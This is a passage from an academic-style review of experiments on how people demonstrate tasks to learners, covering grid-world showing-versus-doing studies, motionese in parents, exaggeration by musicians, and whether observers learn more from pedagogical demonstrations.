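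The reversal makes sense because a demonstration can only show that the best route beats the others, while a comparison can rank two bad routes. In the six-cell grid, a teacher could compare the shortcut through grey with a walk that wanders through eight white cells before reaching the end. An efficient demonstrator would never take that walk, but the teacher's answer shows whether the penalty for a grey cell is more than 7 times the penalty for a white one.

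## Controlled experiments on people who demonstrate

Machine teaching algorithms use an exact model of how the learner learns, and can search through thousands of lessons for the best one. People who demonstrate a task have only their own judgment, so controlled experiments can test whether they change their behavior to help a learner and how close they come to the best possible lesson. In most of these experiments, online participants move a marker around a grid. The researchers ask one group to do the task and another to show it.

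### Choosing a route to a goal

Ho and colleagues reported two such experiments in 2016. In Experiment 1, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals, marked %, & and #. Everyone first practiced searching for the reward without help. After that, the instructions on each trial gave its location. People in the doing group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. People in the showing group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X", and learned that their bonus would depend on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

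Participants could reach the & goal by going right and then up, or up and then right. Someone heading for # might also start by going right, so going up first is better evidence that the goal is &. The % goal offered a similar choice. Each goal came up three times. People in the showing group took the more informative route on an average of 1.82 of the three trials (61%), compared with 1.05 (35%) in the doing group (p < .001).

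The model didn't predict a difference between the groups on the way to #, but people who were showing changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 of the three trials, compared with 0.26 in the doing group (p = .03). Ho and colleagues suggest that the people who were showing swerved to signal that they were heading directly for the goal. The researchers tested for this difference only after noticing it in the data, so the p-value overstates the evidence for it.

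The doing group's behavior is just as hard to explain with the model. If a goal is two cells across and two cells up, four of the six shortest routes turn more than once, and someone who only wants to get there has no reason to avoid them. A reviewer of the paper by Ho and colleagues pointed out that, in its illustration of ordinary planning, these swerving routes are probably more likely, taken together, than the single-turn routes. But people in the doing group rarely swerved on the way to #. They seem to have a habit of turning only once, which the model leaves out.

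Every demonstration in this experiment ended at the goal, so a partner who watched to the end could hardly miss it. Ho and colleagues found that people choose clearer routes when asked to show a goal, but they report no data on whether those routes helped anyone learn it.

### Colored tiles

Demonstrators had more to teach in Experiment 2, which used the eight reward functions that make orange, purple and cyan tiles each either safe or dangerous. A yellow tile ended the round. All 58 participants first played the learner. For each reward function, they explored one grid to find out which colors were safe, then used what they had learned in a different grid.

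The researchers then told everyone which colors were safe and collected one demonstration per reward function from each person. Both groups earned 2 cents per point. The researchers also told the 29 people in the showing group that another person would watch them and use what he learned in a separate grid, and that his points would count toward their bonus.

The table compares the two groups' routes. Entropy measures how evenly a person spread her visits over the three colors and is zero if she visited only one. The second measure counts tiles only from the first colored tile onward.

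| Measure | Showing | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the colors visited | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of visits that were to colored tiles | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 1.38 | 0.10 |

All three differences are statistically significant (p < .01), and the largest by far is in returns to earlier tiles. For that measure, the published standard errors of 0.22 and 0.03 would imply a t statistic of about 5.8, but the paper gives 2.82. Either value would be significant.

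The two groups earned about the same total reward (p = .80). As a reviewer had observed, a long path across safe tiles earns exactly as much as a short one, so the demonstrators' detours took a little more time but lost them no points. The experiment therefore shows that people will take informative detours when doing so doesn't reduce their reward, but leaves open whether they would still take them if it did.

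### One dataset in three papers

Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the colored-tile experiment, without replicating it, in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* and later in *Communication in Action*. All three papers use the same 464 demonstrations by 58 people, so they count as one experiment. The later two add better models and new participants who watched the demonstrations, but any peculiarity of the original sample, grid or instructions affects all three. No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026.

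### Ruling out mere randomness

Someone who simply wandered more would also visit more colors and return to more tiles. A reviewer raised this objection in 2016 and suggested that an ordinary planner with a higher temperature would be a fairer comparison.

In the published paper, Ho and colleagues let the ordinary planner's temperature vary. The ordinary planner fit the doing group better than the pedagogical model did, while the pedagogical model fit the showing group better. The pedagogical model has four adjustable settings and the ordinary planner has one. That extra flexibility alone could have explained the pedagogical model's better fit to the showing group, but it didn't give the model an advantage with the doing group.

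The fitted temperatures are also evidence against the idea that the showing group simply acted more randomly. In the doing group, the best-fitting temperature was 0.02 for seven of the eight reward functions and 0.04 for the other. In the showing group, it was higher for the four reward functions in which purple was safe, and stayed at 0.02 for the four in which purple was dangerous. If the instruction to show had just made people careless, the temperature should have risen for all eight.

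In 2018, Ho and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better a model fits with extra parameters, to check whether planning over an observer's beliefs explained the demonstrations better than ordinary planning. It did for seven of the eight reward functions in the showing group and one of the eight in the doing group. Eight tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time, so the one positive result in the doing group is weak evidence of a real effect.

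*Communication in Action* contains the strongest version of this test. Ho and colleagues fitted both models to each person separately. Belief-directed planning has three extra parameters per person, or 87 for a group of 29. If these parameters were useless, the test statistic would average about 87. It was 100.78 for the doing group, which is within the range of chance (p = .15), and 391.60 for the showing group (p < 10⁻³⁹). When the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, they never got a difference between the groups as large as the real one.

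This rules out randomness as the explanation because the ordinary planner has a temperature parameter, so it can already represent a person who acts erratically. Belief-directed planning fits better only if people leave the efficient route where doing so would inform an observer. Random wandering would take them onto white and dangerous tiles as well as safe colored ones. People could still be following a simple rule such as "touch every safe color", which the test can't rule out because neither model represents one.

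### Risky jumps

Ho and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 80 people in which teaching could reduce the demonstrator's reward. It used the strong and weak jumper tiles from their simulations. Participants earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step. Everyone first practiced as the learner, working out whether the jumpers were strong or weak on 16 grids. The 41 people in the showing group then demonstrated for a partner who had to answer the same question, and they won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

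A strong jumper fails one time in four, and a failed jump over a red tile loses 10 points, so each attempt loses 2.5 points on average. A right answer from the partner is worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so the jump is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 2.5 percentage points.

As in the simulations, a demonstrator would take more risks if she expected her partner to learn by asking why she had tried the jump, but would make extra safe jumps instead if she thought he only counted successes and failures.

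The showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high (p < .0001 for both). A habit of jumping whenever possible could explain the extra jumps, but it less easily explains the larger share of risky ones. Ho and colleagues conclude that people relied on the partner's ability to interpret their intentions. This is better evidence for belief-directed planning than the colored-tile results, because the informative action had a downside for the demonstrator and a simpler theory of the learner predicted something different.

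The model comparison was less clear-cut this time because belief-directed planning also fitted the doing group better than ordinary planning did (a statistic of 174.27 with 117 extra parameters, p < .0001). The gain was much larger for the showing group (1,328.24 with 123 extra parameters). Per person, the statistic was about 4.5 for doing and 32 for showing. The doing group's gain may have arisen because the practice rounds rewarded people for testing the jumpers, and some of the doing group carried on testing them. A good fit to belief-directed planning doesn't prove that a particular person is trying to inform anyone, so the evidence for informing comes from the difference between the groups.

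### Choosing where to start

People may adjust their behavior in the right direction and still teach badly. Cakmak and Lopes measured how far 80 people fell short of the best lesson on the two maps they had used in their simulations. Participants imagined they were teaching a robot to navigate a foreign planet. They clicked on a starting square, and the program drew an optimal path from there. They couldn't make detours or repeat themselves, so they controlled only the starting squares and the number of demonstrations.

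Half of the participants read only a request to choose the most informative paths. The other half also read advice, which Cakmak and Lopes had drawn from their algorithm's solutions, to show all the types of terrain and to start where the alternative routes are also good options. Each person taught one of four tasks. The basic payment was 25 cents, and whoever trained the best learner with the fewest examples would win $4.

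The table gives the number of people out of ten who taught optimally and the average share of possible reward weights that their demonstrations did not rule out.

| Task | Optimal without advice | Optimal with advice | Weights left without advice | Weights left with advice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of ground equally costly | 3 | 4 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Dark ground ten times as costly | 0 | 4 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
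| Two equally valuable targets | 2 | 6 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| One target worth twice as much | 0 | 3 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

In total, 5 of the 40 people without advice taught optimally (12.5 percent), compared with 17 of the 40 with advice (42.5 percent). A chi-squared test on these totals gives a p-value of about .003. The evidence for each individual task is weaker. Cakmak and Lopes write that the reduction in uncertainty was significant only for the task with two equal targets, but their table gives p = .07 for that task and p < .05 for the one with a penalty for dark ground.

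The few people who taught optimally without advice seem to have understood what they were doing. One wrote of trying "to involve as many crossroads as possible". Less successful teachers assumed that the longest path must be the most informative, or started so close to the goal that there was nothing left to decide. Some gave one demonstration where the task needed two. The advice didn't eliminate these mistakes, and the average lesson remained far from the best one in every task. It's also unclear how well the advice would work on other tasks, because Cakmak and Lopes derived it from solutions to the same four tasks.

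### Teachers who simply played well

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) found little sign of showing in a faster game. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a map with four clusters of five objects, which was enough time to reach only one cluster. Circles earned points, squares lost points and triangles did neither. Color determined how many points each circle or square earned or lost. The learner saw the shapes and colors but not the values. After each of ten rounds, a teacher who could see the values either played the same map while the learner watched or sent the learner a chat message. Some teachers also saw the learner's shapes and colors, and others saw only the values.

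The conditions seemed ideal for showing, because both players earned the same bonus, which depended only on the learner's score. The points a teacher collected in a demonstration didn't count, so she could have picked up a square just to reveal that it was bad. Most teachers instead collected the highest score they could. Their totals did not differ significantly from those of solo players who saw the values (p = .35). In the rounds where teachers scored less than the maximum, Sumers and colleagues found no clear strategy, such as picking up a single object to show its value.

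The learners still benefited, as their average final scores show.

| Learner's source of help | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| Demonstrations by a teacher who saw shapes, colors and values | 98 |
| Demonstrations by a teacher who saw only values | 105 |
| Messages from a teacher who saw shapes, colors and values | 100 |
| Messages from a teacher who saw only values | 59 |

Solo players who could see the values averaged 168. Watching a competent performance therefore closed about 40 percent of the gap between knowing none of the values and seeing them all, even though the performance was apparently no different from ordinary play.

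### What language can convey and demonstrations can't

Messages were of little use when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. Teachers who shared the learner's view wrote about colors and shapes, which the learner could use on any map. The others had to write about particular objects or places, such as "top left corner is the best", which helped little on the next map. Demonstrators didn't have this problem, because they could play well without knowing what the objects looked like to the learner.

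Language, when it worked, was more precise than demonstration. A teacher who picks up a pink circle doesn't show whether its value comes from being pink, being a circle or both. Sumers and colleagues estimated learners' preferences from their choices in the last three rounds. Learners who had watched demonstrations put more weight on circles in general. Only those with a fully sighted chat partner gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of color and shape.

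Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, tested this difference with 208 pairs by varying the complexity of the lesson. Each object now had a color, a shape and a fill, and was worth either plus or minus one point. Simple rules used one feature, such as "triangles are good", harder ones combined two, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest involved all three. Language conveyed the rules more accurately than demonstration, and its advantage grew with complexity (p < .001 for the interaction). Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one, although the evidence for this was weak (p = .045).

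In a further experiment with 284 pairs, some of the teachers could not see the features. This badly impaired teaching by language but not by demonstration, as in 2020. Sumers and colleagues infer that language can convey a rule directly, while a demonstration gives the learner examples from which to work out the rule.

The demonstrators again mostly played for points. Of their 1,430 demonstrations, 1,078 (75 percent) earned the highest possible score. The rate did not differ significantly between simple and harder rules, or between teachers who could and couldn't see the features (p = .21). One hint that they did more than play for points came from a map where the best corner held five good objects. Most teachers collected all five and then moved as far as they could toward the next best corner. They might have been showing where else to go, or just trying to reach more points before time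 ran out.

### Why the results conflict

In the tile experiments, people changed their routes when they had a learner, but in the collecting games they apparently didn't. Ho is an author of all these papers, so the conflicting results don't come from rival laboratories.

Part of the difference between the two results may come from the choice of measure. Sumers and colleagues looked mainly at scores, and the colored-tile experiment would have shown no effect on scores either, since both groups won about the same total. Its groups differed in how they reached the goal. But players in the collecting game have less freedom to vary their routes without lowering their scores. Eight seconds is barely enough to collect the good objects in one cluster, so a player who wants the best score can vary little more than the order in which she collects them. On the tile grid, a player can wander over safe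 tiles for as long as she likes and still collect the full reward.

Pay doesn't explain the conflict, because it favored teaching more strongly in the collecting games. Teachers in those 2020 games earned a bonus only for what the learner achieved, while people who showed the tiles earned points for their own performance as well as the partner's. Lost points don't explain the conflict either, for the same reason and because people in the jumper experiment risked points to teach.

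Lost time is a more plausible deterrent. A teacher who spends two seconds on a worthless triangle to show that it is worthless has two seconds fewer to show which objects are good. She also has less to gain from departing from ordinary play than the colored-tile demonstrators, who had only one attempt per reward function, on a grid where the efficient route could miss a safe color. Over ten rounds, her learner sees her make good choices on ten different maps with objects scattered across them. In Brown and Niekum's simulations, optimal actions from random states taught the learner almost as well as a planned lesson when features were scattered over the grid.

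The experiments also differ in how many possibilities the learner has to consider. The tile learner chooses among eight reward functions, and the jumper learner between two possibilities. One visit to a colored tile is nearly enough to show whether that color is safe. In the 2023 game, each of eight kinds of object is good or bad, which allows 2⁸ = 256 rules. A teacher who wants to plan for the learner's beliefs has to guess which of these rules the learner is considering. Teachers played for points just as often when the rule was simple, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the number of possible rules, because the learner faces the same 256 whichever rule is true.

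Practice as the learner may matter most. Before demonstrating, the colored-tile participants had been learners for all eight reward functions, and the jumper participants had answered their partner's question 16 times, so both groups knew from experience which observations were useful. Participants in the 2020 game had two practice rounds alone, only one of which used the learner's view, and a third with their partner. Cakmak and Lopes's procedure included no practice as a learner, and only one person in eight taught optimally without advice. These results fit the explanation but can't confirm it, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

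None of these experiments varied the possible causes one at a time. Researchers could do so in the collecting game by letting some teachers practice as learners first and giving others more time than the best score requires. If extra time alone led to detours and repetitions, the lack of practice would matter less than it now seems to.

### Whether teachers follow what the learner believes

Belief-directed planning requires a demonstrator to keep track of what the observer has already understood. Demonstrators in the tile experiments never met their observers, so at most they tracked the beliefs of an imaginary one. Ho and colleagues illustrate this kind of planning with a participant who crossed certain boundaries between tiles repeatedly and in a particular order before finishing. A policy based only on the participant's position can't explain this behavior.

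Teachers had a better opportunity to tailor their demonstrations in the collecting games, because they watched the learner play just before each one and could respond to a mistake such as picking up a bad square. But a demonstration that earns the highest possible score on a given map looks much the same whatever the learner did wrong. Three quarters of the demonstrations in the 2023 experiment earned the highest possible score, so the teachers could have tailored those only slightly.

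*Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* found that a robot's reactions can influence a human teacher. When inexperienced people demonstrated actions to a humanoid robot, its gaze and its attempts to copy the action affected whether they repeated the demonstration and how they changed their movements. They demonstrated more slowly when the robot's gaze responded socially than when it was fixed. However, social gaze did not differ significantly from random gaze, which carries no information about what the robot has understood. People may therefore have slowed down because the robot seemed alive, not because they were following its progress. Their response to its copying is better evidence that they followed what it had learned.

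*Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides more precise evidence from an experiment in which 151 people each designed necklaces of ten beads in two colors. Each necklace had to teach an apprentice three short patterns that customers liked. Suppose 0 and 1 stand for the two colors and the patterns are 000, 11 and 001. The necklaces 0001100011 and 0000000111 both contain all three patterns, but the first also fits 46 wrong sets of patterns, while the second fits only 13.

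People tended to choose simpler necklaces than they would have by picking at random from the valid ones. A version of Shafto and colleagues' model, in which the teacher anticipates the learner's inferences, predicted their choices better than random selection did. Ham and colleagues also tested simpler rules of the kind that the tile experiments had not ruled out. A rule that only favored simple necklaces and a rule that only laid out the patterns from left to right both did worse than the full model. The best account was that teachers anticipated the learner's inferences and also expected the learner to read from left to right. In a second experiment, 295 learners did better with necklaces made by people than with those generated by the teaching model, which suggests that the teachers knew something about learners that the model did not include.

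This does not replicate the grid experiments, because a necklace's only purpose is to teach, so its maker never has to choose between doing a task well and showing it clearly. But the result makes it less likely that a complete inability to anticipate a learner's inferences explains why people in the collecting games played normally. People may anticipate those inferences readily when they only have to produce an example, and less readily when they also have to steer a robot within eight seconds.

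## Recordings of how people move when they teach

A demonstrator on a grid chooses only which cell to enter next, but someone showing a learner a real object also chooses how high to lift it, how long to pause and how near to hold it, even when the steps and the goal stay the same. Researchers have recorded these choices on video and with motion sensors, and compared movements made for a learner with those made for someone else or for nobody.

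### Motionese

Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn (2002), in *Evidence for ‘motionese’*, studied whether mothers change their actions for infants as they change their speech. Fifty-one mothers demonstrated five objects, some to their own infant and the others to a familiar adult. Coders scored a video of each interaction on eight dimensions. Six scores were higher for infants, and four of these concerned movement. Mothers held the objects closer to infants, used a larger range of motion, repeated themselves more and simplified their actions. They were also more enthusiastic. The name "motionese" comes from "motherese", the exaggerated way in which adults speak to babies.

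Each mother demonstrated to only one kind of partner, so some of the difference could have come from the mothers themselves. In a later study by Rutherford and Przednowek, cited in *Motion tracking of parents’ infant‐ versus adult‐directed actions* (van Schaik, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), each parent demonstrated to both an infant and an adult. Mothers and fathers showed the same pattern as in the earlier study, so differences between the mothers are an unlikely explanation.

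The evidence on speed is less consistent. Van Schaik and colleagues report that Brand and colleagues found no difference in rate, while Rutherford and Przednowek found that parents moved more slowly for infants. But Rohlfing, Vollmer and colleagues (2022), in *Which “motionese” parameters change with children’s age?*, list rate among the characteristics that parents amplified in Brand and colleagues' 2002 study, which contradicts van Schaik's account. The method may partly explain the inconsistency, since a coder who scores a whole interaction on several dimensions can easily miss a change that affects only some of the actions.

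### Tracking parents' hands

Rohlfing and colleagues filmed 43 mothers and 41 fathers as they stacked cups, put blocks on poles and rings in a box, first for their own child and then for another adult. Software tracked the parent's hands from frame to frame and counted a pause when the hand stayed below 25 pixels per second for more than three frames.

The table gives the averages for the youngest and oldest of three age groups. The last row is the length of the hand's path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends.

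| Measure | Child of 8–11 months | Adult | Child of 24–30 months | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of demonstration (seconds) | 13.3 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| Share of time spent in pauses | 20% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Hand speed (pixels per second) | 149 | 231 | 163 | 248 |
| Relative path length | 2.98 | 2.19 | 1.75 | 1.64 |

Parents also made squarer movements for the youngest children, pausing at corners where they would have moved in a curve for an adult. Rohlfing and colleagues divide the changes into two groups. Pauses and slower movement persisted at every age, and the researchers suggest that they help a child see where one step ends and the next begins. Longer demonstrations, longer paths and squarer movements occurred mainly with the youngest children and probably held their attention.

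The numbers only partly support this division. Parents took twice as long for the youngest children as for adults, but they still took 1.8 times as long for the oldest children. Rohlfing and colleagues report that the gap between child and adult varied with the child's age for only one measure, squareness. Another weakness is that every parent demonstrated to the child first, so practice could account for some of the extra speed with adults.

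Van Schaik and colleagues dealt with the order problem by placing the demonstration to the infant between demonstrations to two adults. Forty parents, 37 of them mothers, showed their 14-month-olds how to use four plastic cylinders. The cylinders differed visibly only in color, and each produced one effect when handled correctly. Shaking one or twisting another made a sound, and pressing a third turned on a light. One adult was the experimenter, who knew the objects, and the other was an actor who pretended never to have seen them. Parents wore markers on their fingers and believed that the study was about how infants and adults learn.

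With all four objects, parents repeated the demonstration more often, held the object closer and let the effect last longer for infants than for adults. They slowed down only with the two objects that made sounds, and made larger movements with only two of the four. Whether a study that averages over objects finds slowing could therefore depend on which objects it uses.

How an object works also affects what parents repeat. In *Repetition in infant-directed action depends on the goal structure of the object* (2009), 39 mothers demonstrated six objects to infants. Three of the objects produced an interesting result only after several actions in the right order, and mothers were more likely to repeat the whole series with these. A mother who thought about her infant's need to learn the order would do this, but so would one who only wanted to produce the result again, since that requires every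 step.

### Teaching a melody or playing it together

People also exaggerate their movements to coordinate with partners they aren't teaching. Someone carrying a table with a friend may swing it wide before a turn to show which way she is going. In *Distinct kinematic markers of demonstration and joint action coordination?*, McEllin, Knoblich and Sebanz (2018) compared teaching and coordination in one task. They projected a ten-key xylophone onto a table and gave adults with no musical training a drumstick with a motion sensor in its head.

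In the first of three experiments, one member of each pair learned a four-note melody. She played it twice alone, while her partner faced the wall, and then twice for him. He then tried to play it himself. In the other two experiments, the pair had to play the melody at the same time. The follower didn't know the melody in the second experiment but had practiced it in the third. Each experiment had 12 pairs. The table shows how the demonstrator or leader changed her strokes compared with playing alone.

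| Task | Partner knows the melody | Height of the stroke | Speed on the way up | Speed on the way down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | No | Higher | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Playing together | No | Higher | Slower | Slower |
| Playing together | Yes | Higher | No reliable change | Slower |

People raised the stick higher in all three experiments (p = .004, .032 and below .001), so a high stroke doesn't show that someone is teaching. McEllin and colleagues conclude that no movement cue in their recordings was unique to teaching. The changes in speed depended on what a partner had to predict. Leaders raised the stick slowly for followers who didn't know the melody, which gave them more time to work out which key came next. Leaders brought the stick down slowly whether or not followers knew the melody, because all of them had to know when it would land.

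The evidence that teachers didn't slow down is weak. In his doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action*, McEllin writes that the teaching experiment may have been too small to detect a change in speed. The slowing on the way down fell just short of significance (p = .06), and he had chosen the number of pairs mainly to compare the experiments with each other.

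The greater height could also have more than one explanation. The demonstrator always played alone first, with nobody watching. A condition in which someone watched but didn't have to learn or join in would show whether an audience is enough to make people raise the stick.

### Pianists who teach a technique

Musicians are a harder test because good playing is already full of deliberate contrasts. Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022), in *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, asked trained pianists to play the same music as if for an audience and as if for students. The imagined students knew the notes and wanted to learn a marked technique by listening. In half of the trials the technique was articulation, playing notes either smoothly connected (legato) or short and separate (staccato). In the other half it was dynamics, the contrast between loud and soft.

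The analysis covered 31 pianists in the first experiment, who played a simple scale, and 20 in the second, who played a passage adapted from a Clementi sonatina. A digital piano recorded when each key was pressed and released, and how fast it went down, which determines the loudness on a range from 0 to 127. The staccato gap is given in milliseconds for the first experiment. For the second, it is given as a share of the average time between notes, because the pianists chose their own tempo.

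| Measure | Scale, teaching | Scale, performing | Sonatina, teaching | Sonatina, performing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after a staccato note | 134 ms | 128 ms | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Loudness of loud notes | 82.8 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 81.5 |
| Loudness of soft notes | 60.6 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| Rise from soft to loud | 24.3 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 16.1 |
| Drop from loud to soft | 14.1 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 14.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except those for loud and soft notes in the scale. The largest changes came where the music switched between loud and soft. In the sonatina, pianists who were teaching made the rise from soft to loud 29 percent larger. Tominaga and colleagues had predicted the sonatina result, but they looked at the switches in the scale only after seeing that the overall loudness had hardly changed. Legato didn't change in either piece, perhaps because the notes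 already overlapped as much as the tempo allowed.

The pianists mostly changed only what they were teaching. When teaching articulation, they separated staccato notes more and played about 2 percent slower, but they did neither when teaching dynamics. In one small exception, teaching articulation with the scale also affected the loudness of staccato and legato notes differently (p = .011), though neither kind of note changed reliably on its own. This effect didn't recur with the sonatina.

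In the first experiment, the instructions for teaching had stressed expression more than the instructions for performing. The second experiment corrected this by stressing expression equally in both, and the exaggeration remained. This comparison is stronger than the one with the xylophone because the pianists imagined listeners in both conditions, so imagining an audience can't explain the difference.

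But the changes are small. The extra gap after a staccato note in the scale is about 5 milliseconds, and Tominaga and colleagues didn't test whether students would hear it or learn from it. The pianists also had no student in the room to adapt to. Only 10 of the 31 pianists in the first experiment and 11 of the 20 in the second had ever taught, most of them for a few years.

### Emphasis or inference

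In these studies, people perform actions differently when they teach, and some of the changes depend on the object or the technique. Belief-directed planning would produce such changes, but so would a habit of exaggerating whatever matters. A pianist with this habit would play loud notes louder and soft notes softer for any student, without considering what the student might conclude.

An example can separate the two explanations. Suppose a teacher wants gaps of 100 milliseconds between notes, and her student thinks the right gap is either 100 or 130 milliseconds, with equal probability. He expects a player's gaps to vary around the target in a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 20 milliseconds. After he hears a gap of x, the odds in favor of the true target μ₁ over the wrong one μ₂ are

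exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)(x − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) / σ²]

If she plays the gap exactly right, his belief in the true target rises to 0.75. If she shortens it to 90 milliseconds, his belief rises to 0.87. But if the wrong target he has in mind is 70 milliseconds instead of 130, shortening the gap to 90 would leave his belief at 0.59, while lengthening it to 110 would raise it to 0.87. A teacher who takes his beliefs into account moves away from his likely mistake, so she sometimes makes the notes less separate than they should be, whereas one with a habit of emphasis lengthens the gap in both cases.

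None of these studies told demonstrators which mistake their learner was likely to make. The jumper experiment on the grid came closer, because the two accounts of the learner predicted different jumps. Among the recordings of movement, the best evidence that people consider what a partner knows is that xylophone leaders raised the stick slowly only for followers who didn't know the melody. McEllin argues that the leaders took the follower's knowledge into account when planning the stroke. But a follower who doesn't know the next key may hesitate, and the leader may simply be waiting so that they stay together. Different people took part in the two experiments, and none of these leaders was trying to teach.

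Parents, by contrast, can respond to a real learner. Rohlfing and colleagues cite earlier work in which parents treated an infant's glance toward the next object as a sign of understanding if it came during a pause. If the glance came during a movement, they seemed to take it as inattention and changed how far they moved. Rohlfing and colleagues conclude that the changes in parents' movements come from this exchange as well as from an intention to teach. A parent could respond this way by following a rule such as "move more when he looks away", without any view about what the infant believes.

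*Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* describes long-tailed macaques that cleaned their teeth with strands of hair. When only her infant was nearby, a mother paused more, repeated the action more often and kept going longer in each bout than when she was alone. On a recording, this looks much like motionese. But the mother may simply be responding to the infant's presence, or the infant may be interrupting her. So pauses and repetitions in a human demonstration are, by themselves, poor evidence that the demonstrator has worked out what the learner will infer.

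### Machines that copy the movement

*How infant‐directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration* points out that parents who exaggerate an action show their infant a version that differs from the one the infant is supposed to learn. An infant who wants to stack cups can ignore the extra height and the pauses, but a machine that reproduces the recorded movement will copy them too. A robot that copied what parents did for the youngest children in Rohlfing and colleagues' study would take 13.3 seconds to move three objects, including 2.7 seconds standing still. Parents moved the same objects in 6.6 seconds when showing an adult.

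More demonstrations wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a teacher's ordinary errors in height have a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, and she also lifts each cup 3 centimeters higher than necessary to make the lift clear. Averaged over 100 demonstrations, the ordinary errors mostly cancel, shrinking to about 0.2 centimeters, but the extra 3 centimeters remain because she adds them every time. An inverse reinforcement learning program that assumes she is only doing the task may likewise infer that she wants the cup to travel high.

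Exaggeration can help a machine identify which parts of a movement matter. McEllin describes a study by Nagai and Rohlfing in which a computer model directed its attention to whatever stood out most in a scene. Motionese drew the model's attention to important parts of the action, especially the state in which each action ended. Pauses can also help. The rule that Rohlfing and colleagues used to detect them could also divide a demonstration into steps. A robot could then record the cup's position at the end of each step and plan its own route between those positions, without repeating the pauses.

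This advantage is smaller when someone guides a robot's arm by hand or steers it by remote control, because the robot records its own joint positions and doesn't need to pick out a hand in a video. Pauses would still mark the steps, but larger movements would mostly just lengthen the recorded path. The parents, xylophone players and pianists all moved their own bodies, and people may exaggerate less when they have to push a heavy arm or work a controller.

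A teacher might also correct the problem herself if she could see it. In the earlier study of people teaching a humanoid robot, the robot's attempts to copy an action affected how people demonstrated it next. If a robot copied her high lift and long pause, the teacher could then repeat the action plainly at normal speed.

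## Experiments on adults and children who watch demonstrations

A teacher's detours, pauses and repetitions are useful only if the person watching learns more from them. To test this, Ho and colleagues gave new participants the demonstrations from the colored-tile experiment, half of them made by showing and half by doing. They first published the results in 2018, and *Communication in Action* reports the same experiment with a slightly different analysis.

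### Being shown and being told

Each observer watched one animated demonstration, then judged whether each of the three colors was safe or dangerous and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Observers gained 5 cents in bonus for every right answer and lost 5 cents for every wrong one. Half of them read that their partner knew they were watching and was "trying to show you which colors are safe and dangerous". The others read nothing about their partner's purpose. Of the observers who expected teaching, half watched someone who had only been doing the task. Two people saw each combination of demonstration and instruction, for a total of 1,856 observers.

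Showing multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5 (p < .001), and the instruction multiplied them by about 1.14 (p < .05). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 4. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 6, or 86 percent accuracy. Both papers describe these figures as increases in accuracy, but multiplying an accuracy of 80 percent by 1.5 would give an impossible 120 percent. The table converts the two effects for three illustrative starting points.

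| Correct without either | With showing | With the instruction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 63% | 72% |
| 80% | 86% | 82% | 87% |
| 90% | 93% | 91% | 94% |

The published coefficients imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 1.85 for showing. The interval for the instruction runs from just above 1 to about 1.3, so its effect could be negligible. Which colors were safe mattered more than either showing or the instruction. In the 2018 analysis, the odds of a correct judgment differed by a factor of about 2.5 between reward functions one standard deviation apart.

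Ho and colleagues found no interaction between the two effects (p = .52). Showing therefore seems to help even observers who don't know that anyone is teaching them, as the model of the literal observer predicts. But observers in the comparison group were not told whether their partner was teaching, and some may have guessed that she was. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the instruction worked up to 1.4 times as well with showing as with doing, or slightly worse.

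The instruction did no measurable harm to people watching someone who was only doing the task, possibly because wrongly assuming that the demonstrator is teaching helps more often than it misleads. In the four-cell grid, a pragmatic observer, who makes this assumption, becomes almost certain of something false when the demonstrator casually walks past a safe orange tile. But when orange is dangerous, a person who is only doing the task usually takes the white route, as a teacher would. If orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a literal observer of ordinary behavior gives the truth an average probability of 0.59, while a pragmatic observer gives it 0.69.

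The same grid suggests why the instruction had so little effect on accuracy. Literal and pragmatic observers who had to answer yes or no would both call orange dangerous after the white route and safe after the orange one. An observer's knowledge that he is being taught often changes how sure he is without changing his answer. The confidence ratings fit this explanation. Showing raised confidence by 3.3 points and the instruction raised it by 3.6, even though showing improved accuracy about three times as much as the instruction did, measured in log-odds.

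The reason showing was effective is less clear. People who were showing stepped on more colored tiles and returned to them more often, which gave their observers more evidence. The experiment did not compare these demonstrations with equally long ones that were not meant to teach.

### Judging the jumper tiles

Ho and colleagues repeated the design with the jumper tiles. Each of 320 observers watched one demonstrator play 16 rounds and judged after each whether her jumpers were strong or weak. Ho and colleagues report that the odds of a correct judgment were 2.31 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing, though their coefficient of 0.90 corresponds to 2.46. The instruction had no effect on accuracy (p = .90), and neither showing nor the instruction changed observers' confidence.

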